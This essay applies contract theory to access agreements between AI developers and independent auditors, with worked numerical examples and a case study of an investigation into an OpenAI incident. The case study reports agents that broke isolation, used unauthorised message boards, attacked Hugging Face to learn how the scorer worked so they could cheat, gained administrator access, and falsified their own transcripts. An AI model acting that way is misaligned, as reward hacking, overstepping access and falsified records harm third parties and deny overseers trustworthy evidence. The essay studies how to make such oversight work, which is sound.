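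One remedy is to choose what to audit only after the developer has done the work. If the developer in the illustration knew that the auditor would then pick one of the two areas by coin toss, it would go back to assigning five engineers to each. Another remedy, suggested by Holmstrom and Milgrom, is to give the easily measured tasks and the hard-to-measure ones to different people. A developer could reserve some engineers' time for safety work that no auditor will examine.

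### Safety effort and cooperation effort

Besides cooperation effort, the auditor cannot observe the developer's safety effort, which is work that makes the model or its use less dangerous, such as fixing training tasks that reward cheating. A developer that expects a thorough audit has a reason to put in more safety effort, since the auditor will then find less. It has much less reason to cooperate well, because cooperation raises the chance that the auditor finds any remaining problems.

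The engineer who can repair a monitoring system is often the one who can explain its logs to the auditor. After an incident, time that engineer spends with the auditor may delay the repair.

Poor cooperation can weaken safety effort, as in the following example with invented numbers. A model has a serious flaw with probability 0.2 if the developer makes a safety effort and 0.6 if it doesn't. An auditor with all the evidence finds an existing flaw with probability 0.5. If the auditor finds the flaw, the developer loses 100, for instance through lost customers.

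With full evidence, the developer expects to lose 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30 without safety effort and 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 with it, so safety effort reduces its expected loss by 20.

Now let the developer supply only a share *k* of the evidence, which cuts the chance of detection to 0.5*k*. Withholding has a cost of its own, 20(1 − *k*)², because staff have to sort the files and someone may notice. The developer does not yet know whether its model has the flaw. If the probability of a flaw is *p*, its total expected cost is:

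50*pk* + 20(1 − *k*)²

This cost is lowest when the developer withholds a share 1 − *k* = 1.25*p* of the evidence. With safety effort, *p* is 0.2, so the developer supplies 0.75 of the evidence and expects to lose 8.75. Without safety effort, it supplies only 0.25 and expects to lose 18.75. Safety effort now saves the developer 10, half as much as before, because a developer that skips it can reduce its losses by withholding evidence.

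The table shows what happens if one of the costs doubles. The middle columns are for a developer that has made the safety effort.

| Situation | Share of evidence supplied | Chance of finding an existing flaw | Value of safety effort to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evidence guaranteed | 1 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Developer can withhold | 0.75 | 0.375 | 10 |
| Being found out costs 200 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 |
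| Withholding costs twice as much | 0.875 | About 0.44 | 15 |

Doubling the cost of being found out makes matters worse because the developer withholds more evidence, and withholds all of it if it has made no safety effort. If safety effort cost the developer 12, it would do the work if the auditor were sure to get full evidence or if withholding cost twice as much, but not in the other two situations. Small penalties would not be enough either. If being found out cost only 50, safety effort would be worth 7.5 to the developer, which is less than the 12 it costs.

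Withholding also makes the audit report less informative. With full evidence, the auditor finds a flaw in 30% of careless developers and 10% of careful ones. When developers can withhold evidence, the auditor finds a flaw in 7.5% of each group. The two rates are equal only because of these particular numbers, but in general a careless developer has more to hide and hides more, so a clean report is weaker evidence of care.

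The usual theory of deterrence is more favourable to penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, who argued that people weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves that in its model a larger penalty can only help the side doing the audits. One of its examples is an American benefit programme that pays only people who report less than $2,000 in countable assets. Claimants may lie, but an audit always exposes the lie, whereas in the example above the audited party decides how much the audit can expose.

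The example is simplified because it treats all evidence as equally revealing. A developer that knows which file is damaging could supply the other 99% of the evidence and still hide the flaw.

### The investigation at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the best-documented case of an auditor working with partial evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in detail what the investigators received and when.

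The breach began in ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat.

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed to give access to Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their seven questions covered which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they hid it. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed.

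Other matters were out of scope, including whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators started work a week before OpenAI gave a talk about the incident at the Black Hat security conference, according to Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. In the talk, OpenAI disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July, both of which fell outside the agreed dates.

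The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticised OpenAI for dictating the terms. OpenAI did give reasons for the start and end dates. The start date was when a model first gained administrator access to the software the agents used to communicate, and the end date was when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face occurred. METR's evidence supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope.

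The investigators were due to spend two days on site. They began with about 80 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 message-board entries, then asked for more. OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, only late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

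On 3 August the auditors sent OpenAI a list of the data that would settle the matter, and offered to go ahead without it if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying the full data would take substantial extra time to assemble, and invited them back to ask questions.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators measured the gaps in their transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the authors of only three in their transcripts. A more detailed search by OpenAI later found six. OpenAI also repeated the test with about 300 messages and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It told the investigators this on 12 August and invited them back a third time to work with a fuller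 set.

That set arrived on 15 August. OpenAI had chosen the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, but it chose these 1,196 with a simple search for use of the message board. They brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 99 to agents in the set. They concluded that they now had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity.

The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts by making it look as if a command had produced a different output. About 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications, all of them apparently small tests. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the published account would have missed this.

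OpenAI did not let the investigators run the main model. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants in such cases: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators interviewed staff and eventually got nearly complete transcripts.

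OpenAI also gave the investigators practical help. When safety filters interfered with their AI tools, OpenAI supplied a version without the filters. It also raised the tools' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute. Nine of its researchers spoke with the investigators in some depth.

The investigators agreed in advance that they could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI let them publish 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had over 100, so they paraphrased others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The report came out on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI's own, which they had not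 seen.

In a footnote to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, METR admits that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy criticized only OpenAI, for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. He wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

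OpenAI did not supply the missing data when the investigators listed it on 3 August, but it provided a fuller set after random sampling had shown how much was missing. That fits the worked example, in which a company has more to lose by withholding data when the gap is visible. It would also fit a willing company that was still collecting its own data. OpenAI measured the shortfall itself and reported an unflattering number. It also had a use for the results, since its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed its own analysis.

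### Gaps with innocent causes

Evidence can be missing even when nobody is hiding it. OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way, and its staff were unusually busy. The company told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the times of individual agent actions with the time and computing power available. Other records no longer existed because the agents' workspaces had crashed and reset. The investigators estimate that records of 3% to 4% of the activity are missing for this reason.

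Ordinary engineering work also causes delays. Keeping a test model running with the right permissions is awkward while engineers rebuild the system that serves it. Fast-growing organisations move people around, so the auditor's contact may leave partway through the audit, and their replacement may not know what the auditor has already requested. A developer might also be shading (withholding effort) in response to a grievance.

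To include this burden in the worked example, suppose a developer knows that its model has no flaw, but supplying all of the evidence would take engineering time worth 4. Its cost is now 4*k* + 20(1 − *k*)², which is lowest when *k* is 0.9. Even an innocent developer therefore leaves out a tenth of the evidence to save engineering time. Paying for that time would lead the developer to supply all of the evidence, whereas a larger penalty for flaws would have no effect.

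An auditor should not treat every gap as concealment, because penalizing honest developers for gaps they could not avoid would give them less reason to open their files.

### Clauses that make gaps visible

Both the example and the OpenAI case suggest that an access agreement should make missing evidence easy to notice. The auditor can then ask for the evidence, and a developer with an innocent explanation can give it.

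An agreement can start by requiring the developer to log each training run, test and serious alert automatically, in numbered entries that staff cannot delete unnoticed. This duty has to begin before the audit. Otherwise, a developer that expects an audit can keep fewer records, which is easier than withholding them later and much harder to detect.

A completeness statement covers what the logs miss. In it, the developer names the systems it searched, the search terms it used, and any relevant records it knows it has lost or left out. OpenAI gave several such assurances, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that the investigators were missing no critical steps from the ten days before it wiped an earlier message board on 6 July. The investigators could not check everything, but they reported which claims rested on OpenAI's word. A signed statement also gives the auditor specific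 claims to check. It is easier to prove that a developer did not search a system it claimed to have searched than to prove that it searched carelessly.

An auditor can use random sampling to test a developer's statement that its records are complete. If the developer has left out a share *m* of the records, a random sample of *n* records from the full list will include at least one missing record with probability 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If 5% are missing, this probability is 64% for a sample of 20 and 95% for a sample of 60.

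Sampling needs a full list that the developer did not compile for the auditor. The investigators at OpenAI had one because the agents had written the message board themselves. But by the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it, so the investigators could not rule out that some entries had changed. In an ordinary audit, billing records could serve as the list, since every training run uses computing power that somebody has to account for.

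These clauses do not cover evidence outside the agreed scope. Even with a perfect sample of July's messages, the investigators would not have learned about May. Complying with the clauses also takes developer time that could go into safety work, so it makes sense to check a few important kinds of record thoroughly.

The agreement should also specify what happens when a check fails. If, say, more than 5% of a sample is missing, a clause could give the auditor a right to return without an invitation and require the report to include the size of any remaining gap.

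## Rigid and flexible access clauses

Flexible access clauses can help because nobody knows at signing how many days an audit will need. For example, a clause might let the auditor return when too many records are missing. But the parties can later disagree about any choice the contract leaves open, and such disagreements may damage the goodwill that the auditor needs from the other party.

In standard contract theory, leaving terms open does no harm in itself if both sides know the facts and can pay each other, because they can wait until they know what they need and then bargain to the best outcome. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) reached a different conclusion by adding resentment to the theory.

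### The Hart and Moore model

A buyer and a seller sign a contract when each still has plenty of other partners to choose from. By the time they learn what the goods are worth and what they cost to supply, neither can easily find another partner. Hart and Moore use the example of a wedding. Six months ahead, a family can choose among many caterers, but a week ahead it can hardly replace the one it hired. If the contract permits several outcomes, such as any price between two limits, the parties then have to pick one.

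Courts can enforce only the letter of a contract. For example, a judge can find out whether a caterer served food, but not whether the cake was as good as it should have been. The contract model assumes that performing in the spirit of the contract is about as burdensome for a party as performing to the letter, so a party that feels well treated will willingly honor the spirit.

Each side feels entitled to the best outcome that the contract allows it, partly because people tend to overrate their own contribution. A side's aggrievement is the gap, in dollars, between that outcome and the one it gets. The aggrieved side then shades, which costs the other side *θ* dollars for each dollar of aggrievement, where *θ* is between 0 and 1. Shading doesn't change the aggrieved side's own payoff.

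Suppose a buyer values a good at 100 and the seller can make it for nothing. Without a contract in advance, they could settle on any price from 0 to 100, say 60. The buyer hoped to pay nothing and feels shortchanged by 60, while the seller hoped for 100 and feels shortchanged by 40. Their total aggrievement is 100, as it would be at any other price, and they lose 100*θ* through shading. If *θ* is 0.2, they lose 20 of the 100 that the trade creates. If they had fixed the price at signing, neither could have hoped for a better one, and they would have lost nothing.

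The parties cannot avoid this loss by bargaining. A court cannot see shading, so it cannot enforce a promise not to shade. Paying the seller more would make the seller less aggrieved but the buyer more aggrieved by the same amount.

In the general case, neither side knows at signing what the article will be worth or cost. If the contract permits any price from *L* to *H*, the expected surplus, meaning the gains from trade minus the losses from shading, is:

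∫ [*v* − *c* − *θ*{min(*v*, *H*) − max(*c*, *L*)}] d*F*(*v*, *c*)

Here *v* is the article's value to the buyer, *c* is the seller's cost, and *F* is their joint probability distribution. The integral adds up the surplus over the cases in which trade takes place, weighted by their probability. Trade takes place if the article is worth at least what it costs (*v* ≥ *c*) and the range contains a price that both sides would accept (*v* ≥ *L* and *c* ≤ *H*).

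The expression in curly brackets is the total aggrievement. The seller can hope for the top price *H*, or for *v* if that is lower, because the buyer would not pay more than the good is worth. The buyer can hope to pay *L*, or *c* if that is higher, because the seller would not sell at a loss. The further apart these two prices are, the more the parties lose.

A wider price range makes trade possible in more cases, but it also causes aggrievement where a fixed price would have worked. In one of Hart and Moore's examples, the value and cost may be 9 and 0, 20 and 10, or 20 and 0. A fixed price of 9 fails if the cost is 10, and a fixed price of 10 fails if the value is 9. A range from 9 to 10 allows trade in all three cases, but if the value is 20 and the cost is 0, the parties argue over the last dollar and lose *θ*.

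A rigid term is better than a flexible one when the cases it handles badly are rare enough. Suppose *θ* is 0.5. If the three cases are equally likely, the range is worth 12.8 on average and the better fixed price is worth 10. If the combination of 20 and 0 has a probability of 98% and the others 1% each, the fixed price is worth 19.7 and the range 19.3.

### Days of access

Applying the model to AI audits is an inference, and the numbers below are invented. An access agreement may not include a price, but the number of days can play a similar role, because with each extra day the auditor learns more, while the developer uses more staff time and gives up more secrecy.

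Suppose each extra day of access raises the auditor's payoff by 2 and lowers the developer's by 2, and *θ* is 0.5. The agreement allows 2 to 10 days, and the auditor gets 4. The auditor hoped for 10 days and got 6 fewer, so its aggrievement is 12 and its shading lowers the developer's payoff by 6. The developer hoped to give only 2 days and gave 2 more than that, so its aggrievement is 4 and its shading lowers the auditor's payoff by 2. The total loss from shading is 8, or 1 for each day between the minimum and maximum. It would still be 8 if the auditor had gotten 7 days.

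An ordinary audit needs 4 days and is worth 10 before any shading. An incident occurs with probability *q*, and the audit is then worth 12 if it lasts 4 days and 40 if it lasts 8. Assume the parties choose the right number of days whenever the contract lets them. A fixed term of 4 days is worth 10(1 − *q*) + 12*q*, or 10 + 2*q*. A range of 2 to 10 days lets the audit run to 8 days after an incident, but the range's width lowers its value by 8 whether or not an incident occurs, so it is worth 10(1 − *q*) + 40*q* − 8, or 2 + 30*q*. The table adds a narrower range and a 4-day term that rises to 8 days if a verifiable event, the trigger, occurs.

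| Clause | Expected value | If *q* = 0.1 | If *q* = 0.2 | If *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 4 days | 10 + 2*q* | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.8 |
| 2 to 10 days | 2 + 30*q* | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 to 8 days | 6 + 30*q* | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 days, rising to 8 on a trigger | 10 + 30*q* | 13 | 16 | 22 |

The wide range beats the fixed term only if *q* is more than 2/7, and the narrow range beats it if *q* is more than 1/7. In standard theory, where nobody shades, both ranges would be worth 10 + 30*q* and would beat the fixed term however unlikely an incident was.

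These figures assume that the fixed term is never changed. In practice a developer can offer more days, as OpenAI did when it invited the investigators of the Hugging Face breach back twice. Hart and Moore consider several views of such renegotiation. On the most favourable one, the parties always reach the efficient outcome but lose a share *θ* of the gain because they resent how it was divided. In the example, going from 4 days to 8 after an incident produces a gain of 28, of which they would lose 14. The fixed term would then be worth 10 + 16*q*, and the thresholds would double to 2/7 for the narrow range and 4/7 for the wide one.

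Hart and Moore find this view too optimistic. If one side knows that the other raised the price in one situation, it will feel entitled to a rise in other situations too, and the parties end up in the same position as if they had agreed on a range. An auditor that got six days after one incident may expect six after the next, even though the contract still promises two.

The model leaves out the value of an audit to people who do not sign the agreement, which is much of the total. Suppose the developer and the auditor receive only a quarter of the audit's worth but bear all the cost of shading. The fixed term is then worth 2.5 + 0.5*q* to them and the narrow range −1.5 + 7.5*q*, so they would choose the narrow range only if *q* were more than 4/7, and would never choose the wide one. On these assumptions, the parties write more rigid agreements than the public would want.

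### What shading might look like

A caterer can shade by skimping on ingredients, refusing a last-minute request that would cost little to meet, or doing only what the contract requires. Hart and Moore find it harder to imagine a buyer shading, but a buyer can quibble about details, pay late or give a bad reference.

An aggrieved developer might answer each of an auditor's questions literally and volunteer nothing. If asked whether any alert fired on 3 June, it could say no without adding that the alert system was down that day. It could take the full five days the agreement allows for each reply, or send a manager to an interview when an engineer would know more.

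An aggrieved auditor has fewer ways to retaliate, but some of them hurt the developer. It could choose the harsher of two accurate wordings, or publish on the first permitted day instead of waiting a week so the developer could announce a fix. It could also say nothing about a bug it noticed outside the agreed scope, which would hurt the public as well as the developer.

Such behaviour is hard to tell apart from hidden effort, and sometimes the motives are mixed. *Overcoming contractual incompleteness* (Frydlinger and Hart, 2023) describes a dispute between a Canadian health authority and a group of hospital doctors called the Hospitalists. The doctors' workload grew as fewer family physicians treated patients in hospital, and the authority repeatedly turned down requests to fund more hours. Some doctors then stopped accepting patients from the emergency room, which was one of their duties.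 This hurt the authority, but it also eased the doctors' exhaustion and kept them from taking on patients they could not treat properly.

Timing may help an auditor tell whether a developer is withholding effort out of self-interest or resentment. A self-interested developer has a reason to save effort from the first day, most of all on expensive tasks. A resentful developer would more probably start after a refused request or a disputed clause, and withhold even small courtesies that take almost no effort. This is an inference from the two theories, and a single audit would rarely produce enough replies to test it.

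### Comparisons with other agreements

A fixed term prevents aggrievement only if both sides accept it as fair. In Hart and Moore's model they do, because they signed when they had other options. A seller who got the market price knows that no other seller got more. Hart and Moore therefore think it matters that the parties settle terms early, while competition still gives them a fairly objective measure of what each contributes.

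The market for embedded audits is a poor measure of this kind because it is new and has few developers and auditors. But auditors can compare their terms with what others received, such as METR's broad access at Anthropic.

Hart and Moore give a tentative account of how people compare their contract with other deals. An employee who accepted a fair wage may become unhappy when the employer later hires someone no better at higher pay. In one of their examples, a contract lets the price vary between 9 and 10, which causes no aggrievement by itself. If similar goods then sell for 4.5 elsewhere, the buyer who pays 9 feels overcharged by 4.5. If they sell for 15, the seller who receives 10 feels underpaid by 5.

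Sam Altman's pledge of employee-like access may have been an outside standard of this sort at OpenAI. The company's November terms were fairly specific, and a specific contract should leave little to resent, but in December Apollo's head of research complained publicly about how narrow the assignment was. He may have been comparing the terms with the pledge, or he may simply have thought, without any grievance, that the evidence would be too thin to support a conclusion.

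A long contract can cause resentment when the outside benchmarks the parties judge it by are likely to change. Hart and Moore suggest that it makes sense to fix the price of catering for a wedding six months away, but perhaps not for one five years away. By the same reasoning, an auditor and a developer might do better to sign for a few months at a time until norms for access settle, even though frequent renewal gives the developer more chances to change the terms.

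### Event triggers

In the days example, the clause with a trigger is best at every value of *q*, because it gives the parties eight days when they need them and leaves nothing to argue about. The clause depends on an event that both sides will recognise. Hart and Moore note that people often have informal understandings about what to do if, say, it rains at the wedding. Rain is easy to agree on, but agreement is harder when the event is a matter of judgment, such as whether one side's costs have really gone up.

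Whether an incident is "serious" is largely a matter of judgment, so a clause triggered by "a serious incident" does little to guarantee the auditor access if the developer decides what counts as one. Better triggers would be facts that the auditor can check, such as a notice to a regulator, a public security advisory, or a failed test of whether the records are complete.

A precise trigger will miss some incidents. Suppose that in the days example only a share *r* of the incidents that need eight days meet the trigger's definition. The clause is then worth 10 + 2*q* + 28*qr*, which is better than the range of 4 to 8 days as long as *q*(1 − *r*), the probability of an incident that the trigger misses, is below 1/7. A trigger that catches half of the incidents is therefore better than the range if the probability of an incident is below 2/7.

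Triggers also have a less obvious drawback. *More is Less* (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, 2023) shows, in a version of the model that allows renegotiation, that a clause about one event can make it harder to agree about other events, because it gives each side a new point of comparison. Suppose an agreement promises four extra days after a serious incident, defined so loosely that it covers anything from one agent's brief escape to the theft of a model. A near miss then falls just outside the definition. The auditor compares it with the mildest incident that would have qualified and asks for nearly four days. The developer compares it with the theft and offers half a day. Without the clause, they might have agreed on two days.

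The clause's value depends on how closely the two sides agree on what is fair. In the model, each side feels entitled to a share ½(1 + *β*) of the gain from a renegotiation, where *β* runs from 0 to nearly 1. If *β* is 0, both think half is fair and can settle anything amicably, so an ambiguous trigger only does harm. If *β* is close to 1, they will fight over every unforeseen event anyway, so it is best to agree in advance on how to handle as many events as possible. Parties that have worked together for years may have come to agree on what is fair, so Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart expect contracts to become less detailed as relationships mature.

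A clause with a precise trigger usually causes no trouble in situations it doesn't cover, but there is an exception. In a numerical example from the same work, the contract sets a price of 45 for an extra component in a situation where it is worth 50 to the buyer and costs the seller 40. In the situation that actually arises, the component is worth 10 and costs 6. With a *β* of 0.5 and no clause, the seller would think 9 a fair price and the buyer 7. With the clause as a comparison, they think 9.5 and 6.5, so the disagreement grows by half. No other price in the clause would have led to a smaller disagreement. This happens because the gain in the situation the contract covers (10) is more than twice the gain in the one that arises (4). An audit agreement with generous terms for disasters could similarly make minor incidents harder to settle.

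Precise definitions also take time to write, and Corrao and colleagues showed that drafting costs favour a few broad categories over fine distinctions. An audit contract could therefore set two or three access periods, each tied to its own event, instead of using a formula that converts the severity of an incident into days of access.

### Narrow ranges and reasons for refusal

If no trigger is suitable, the parties can still keep the range narrow. In the days example, cutting the range from 2–10 to 4–8 saves 4 without giving up anything useful, because nobody ever needs fewer than four days or more than eight. Even if the auditor would never use the upper limit, it can feel deprived when it gets less.

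Some clauses can be left much more flexible than others. Hart and Moore imagine a host who hires a musician without knowing whether the evening will call for Bach or Shostakovich. They conclude that the two should fix the fee in advance, since changing it only moves money from one to the other. If the choice of music matters more than (1 + 2*θ*) times as much to one of them as to the other, that person should make it. Otherwise, it is better to fix the composer in advance too, even if that sometimes means the wrong music.

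With a *θ* of 0.5, the host should choose the music if it matters more than twice as much to the host as to the other party. An access agreement has both rigid and flexible clauses. The auditor may care a great deal about which of a dozen checkpoints to test on a given morning, and the developer hardly at all, so the auditor could choose freely from a long list. The number of days of access matters a lot to both, which is a reason to fix it or tie it to a trigger.

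Another remedy is to require the developer to give a reason whenever it refuses a request, as the GovAI proposal does. Under the model, this could reduce the auditor's resentment as well as discipline the developer. Hart and Moore observe that a party entitled to choose often has to spend time persuading the other side that the choice is reasonable, and that people may accept an unwelcome outcome more readily if it comes from a process they agreed to. An auditor told "the server holding those files also holds customer data, so we need until Thursday to separate them" has less cause for resentment than one told only "no".

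Giving reasons for a refusal takes staff time and helps only if the reasons are true and specific. An auditor repeatedly given only "security" as the reason may well resent that more than a refusal with no explanation.

### Guiding principles

The remedies so far make the contract more exact, or at least oblige the developer to explain itself. Frydlinger and Hart instead try to change what the parties consider fair. They propose that companies write widely accepted social norms into the contract and use them to settle whatever it does not cover. They call this a formal relational contract, and it has six principles: loyalty, equity, honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity. Loyalty means treating the other side's interests as comparable in importance to one's own, and equity means seeking proportionate outcomes.

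In the model, something unforeseen happens and one side can make a concession to the other. With no principles, each side looks only at its own payoff, so one offers nothing and the other expects everything. With them, each gives the other's payoff a weight *λ* of less than one half. In the simplest case, where the concession matters equally to both sides and a parameter for how strongly people dislike lopsided outcomes is set at a half, the side in control offers this fraction of the full concession:

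*λ*² / (*λ*² + (1 − *λ*)²)

Suppose a developer could grant up to four extra days after an event that the agreement does not mention. If *λ* is 0, the developer offers none and the auditor expects four. If *λ* is 0.4, the developer offers about 1.2 days and the auditor expects about 2.8. The gap between offer and expectation shrinks from 4 days to about 1.6, and shading shrinks with it. The auditor also gets more days, which helps if the audit needed them.

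The health authority and the Hospitalists adopted this approach after years of failed negotiations, and signed a contract in July 2018. In the spring of 2020, the pandemic cut the number of patients by 60%, a drop the contract did not provide for. The two sides used the principles to cut the doctors' hours, and therefore their pay, while keeping all of them employed. Both report a much better relationship.

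Accenture had a similar experience in the Netherlands with ISS, which ran its buildings and catering there. Under the old contract, Accenture tended to give ISS low scores for merely meeting the requirements, and ISS responded by performing well only when Accenture was measuring. Managers on both sides say trust has grown since the companies agreed in 2017 to adopt the new approach.

This evidence is weak, as Frydlinger and Hart partly acknowledge. It comes from a handful of cases and relies on interviews with people whose companies had chosen the approach. The companies also introduced joint workshops, a shared vision and regular meetings at the same time, so the results may not be due to the principles alone. Frydlinger, a lawyer, helped develop the method and advises companies that use it, though he did not advise on these contracts.

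A caterer's loyalty to its customer harms nobody else, but an auditor works partly for the public. If loyalty makes an auditor reluctant to report a damaging finding, it defeats the purpose of the audit. An access agreement could limit loyalty and equity to practical matters, such as scheduling, extra days and the burden on staff, and make honesty the only principle governing the auditor's conclusions. Even then, an opportunistic party could threaten to sue over a vague principle to win a concession, a risk that Frydlinger and Hart acknowledge.

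### Whether companies hold grudges

The model describes individual people, so it may not fit a company, where the lawyers who negotiate an access agreement seldom answer the auditor's questions and the engineers who do may never have read it. An engineer who does not know that the contract allowed two to ten days cannot resent giving eight instead of two. Someone who has lost a week of work to the audit may still be annoyed, but a fixed term of eight days would be just as annoying.

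Hart and Moore called their assumptions strong and somewhat ad hoc, and said in 2008 that no experiment supported precisely what they assumed. Laboratory tests, beginning with Fehr, Hart and Zehnder's *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), have since found shading of the kind Hart and Moore predicted, but these tests studied individuals, and the evidence on organisations is mixed. The Hospitalists and the health authority stayed on bad terms for years. ISS was unhappy when another client, the accounting firm PwC, cut the number of meetings that ISS was counting on for profit, but it apparently did not retaliate, though it probably could have.

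A range can cause losses even if nobody bears a grudge. Hart and Moore say that shading can stand in for other losses, such as the time people spend haggling or lobbying for a favourable decision. If an agreement allows anything from two to ten days, the developer's lawyers and the auditor's director may spend several hours arguing over the number, and longer if the range is wider. The figure of 1 per day in the example could also represent that time. The remedies would differ somewhat, because a guiding principle that soothes hurt feelings may do little to shorten a negotiation between lawyers.

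The model also depends on both sides being able to shade. Hart and Moore point out that if only one side can, the parties can avoid the loss by letting that side dictate the terms. That side gets its best outcome and has no grievance, and the other side cannot act on any grievance it has. An auditor afraid to annoy the developer is roughly like the side that cannot shade, so letting the developer set the length of the audit might cause little visible friction, but it would also make audits short. In the original model, the dictating side still picks the efficient outcome because it can charge the other side for it, but auditors do not normally pay for extra days.

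Repeated dealing may also restrain shading. A developer that expects to work with the same auditor next year has a reason to answer its emails promptly, even if it dislikes the terms. Frydlinger and Hart reply that this theory cannot easily explain the Canadian dispute. The health authority and the doctors were always going to keep working together, so they should have cooperated from the start, or at least repaired the relationship quickly. Instead, relations stayed bad for six or seven years, which suggests to Frydlinger and Hart that the doctors were really angry.

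Their reply shows that the prospect of working together again does not always prevent shading, though it may reduce it. In an audit, that prospect probably restrains the auditor more than the developer. An auditor with two or three developers to work with risks losing much of its future work if it falls out with one, while a developer that loses an auditor can approach another.

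## Experiments on rigid and flexible contracts

Economists have tested Hart and Moore's theory mainly by paying students to trade an imaginary product. Shading is easy to see in a laboratory because the experimenter knows everyone's costs and records every decision. None of these experiments involved an audit, so applying their results to access agreements is an inference.

### The Zurich experiment

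Fehr, Hart and Zehnder published the main test, *Contracts as Reference Points—Experimental Evidence*, in 2011. The participants were students in Zurich, none of them studying economics or psychology, who earned about 59 Swiss francs for two hours. Most sessions had 14 buyers and 14 sellers and lasted 15 rounds. In each round a computer formed new groups of two buyers and two sellers, so that nobody could build a reputation. Each buyer could buy one unit and each seller could sell two, so the sellers had to compete. A round went as follows:

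1. Each buyer chose a rigid contract, which has a single price, or a flexible one, which has a price range.
2. The two sellers competed for the contract. A price on their screens started at 35 points and rose by one point every half second until one of them accepted it. That became the price in a rigid contract and the bottom of the range in a flexible one. The top of the range was always 140.
3. The computer drew the seller's cost, which was 20 with a probability of 80% and 80 otherwise. Both sides saw it.
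4. With a flexible contract, the buyer picked a price from the range, paying at least 95 if the cost was high. With a rigid contract, trade went ahead at the fixed price if the cost was low. If it was high, trade failed and each side got 10 points.
5. The seller chose normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 points more and cut the product's value to the buyer from 140 to 100.

Choosing low quality was this experiment's version of shading. A seller who cared only about money would never do it. If all sellers were like that, a buyer could expect 93 points from a flexible contract and 86 from a rigid one, because only the flexible contract allows trade when the cost is high. The actual results were different:

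| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price, low cost | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Average price, high cost | No trade | 98.4 |
| Shading, low cost | 6% | 25% |
| Shading, high cost | No trade | 30% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Trade failed in about a fifth of rigid contracts and in no flexible ones. Buyers still earned more with rigid contracts, because they paid less and got normal quality more often. They chose rigid contracts 38% of the time in the first round and 56% in the last. About half of the buyers said afterwards that they had picked flexible contracts to avoid the risk of earning only 10 points.

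The low price alone does not explain the shading. Under rigid contracts, nearly all sellers accepted about 40 points without retaliating. When a buyer with a flexible contract paid a similar price but could have paid up to 140, sellers shaded more than 40% of the time. Buyers with flexible contracts had to pay at least 75 to get the same quality as under a rigid contract. If sellers simply disliked unequal payoffs, they would have shaded more under rigid contracts, where they got the smaller share.

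Not all sellers behaved as the theory predicts. Of the 68 sellers, 27 never shaded and 24 shaded only under flexible contracts. The other 17 shaded at least once under a rigid contract, though seven of them did so only once and shaded more often under flexible contracts.

The average profits of buyer and seller add up to about 96 points under either type of contract, so the pair lost roughly as much from shading as they gained from trading when the cost was high. The buyers' advantage under rigid contracts came at the sellers' expense. In Hart and Moore's theory, an upfront payment could offset this, but the experiment did not allow one. Fehr and his co-authors also point out that different parameters, such as a higher chance of a high cost, could make flexible contracts better for buyers.

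They then lowered the top of the flexible range from 140 to 95, which left only one possible price when the cost was high. In that case shading fell from 30% to 5%. When the cost was low, shading fell from 25% to 19%, even though buyers paid less than before. This supports the advice to keep ranges narrow.

### Competition before signing

Hart and Moore had argued that people accept a fixed price as fair because a market set it. To test this, the Zurich team replaced the auction with a computer that drew prices at random from earlier auctions. Prices were therefore similar, but sellers had not competed for them. Shading under rigid contracts rose from 6% to 16%, and buyers chose rigid contracts only 28% of the time.

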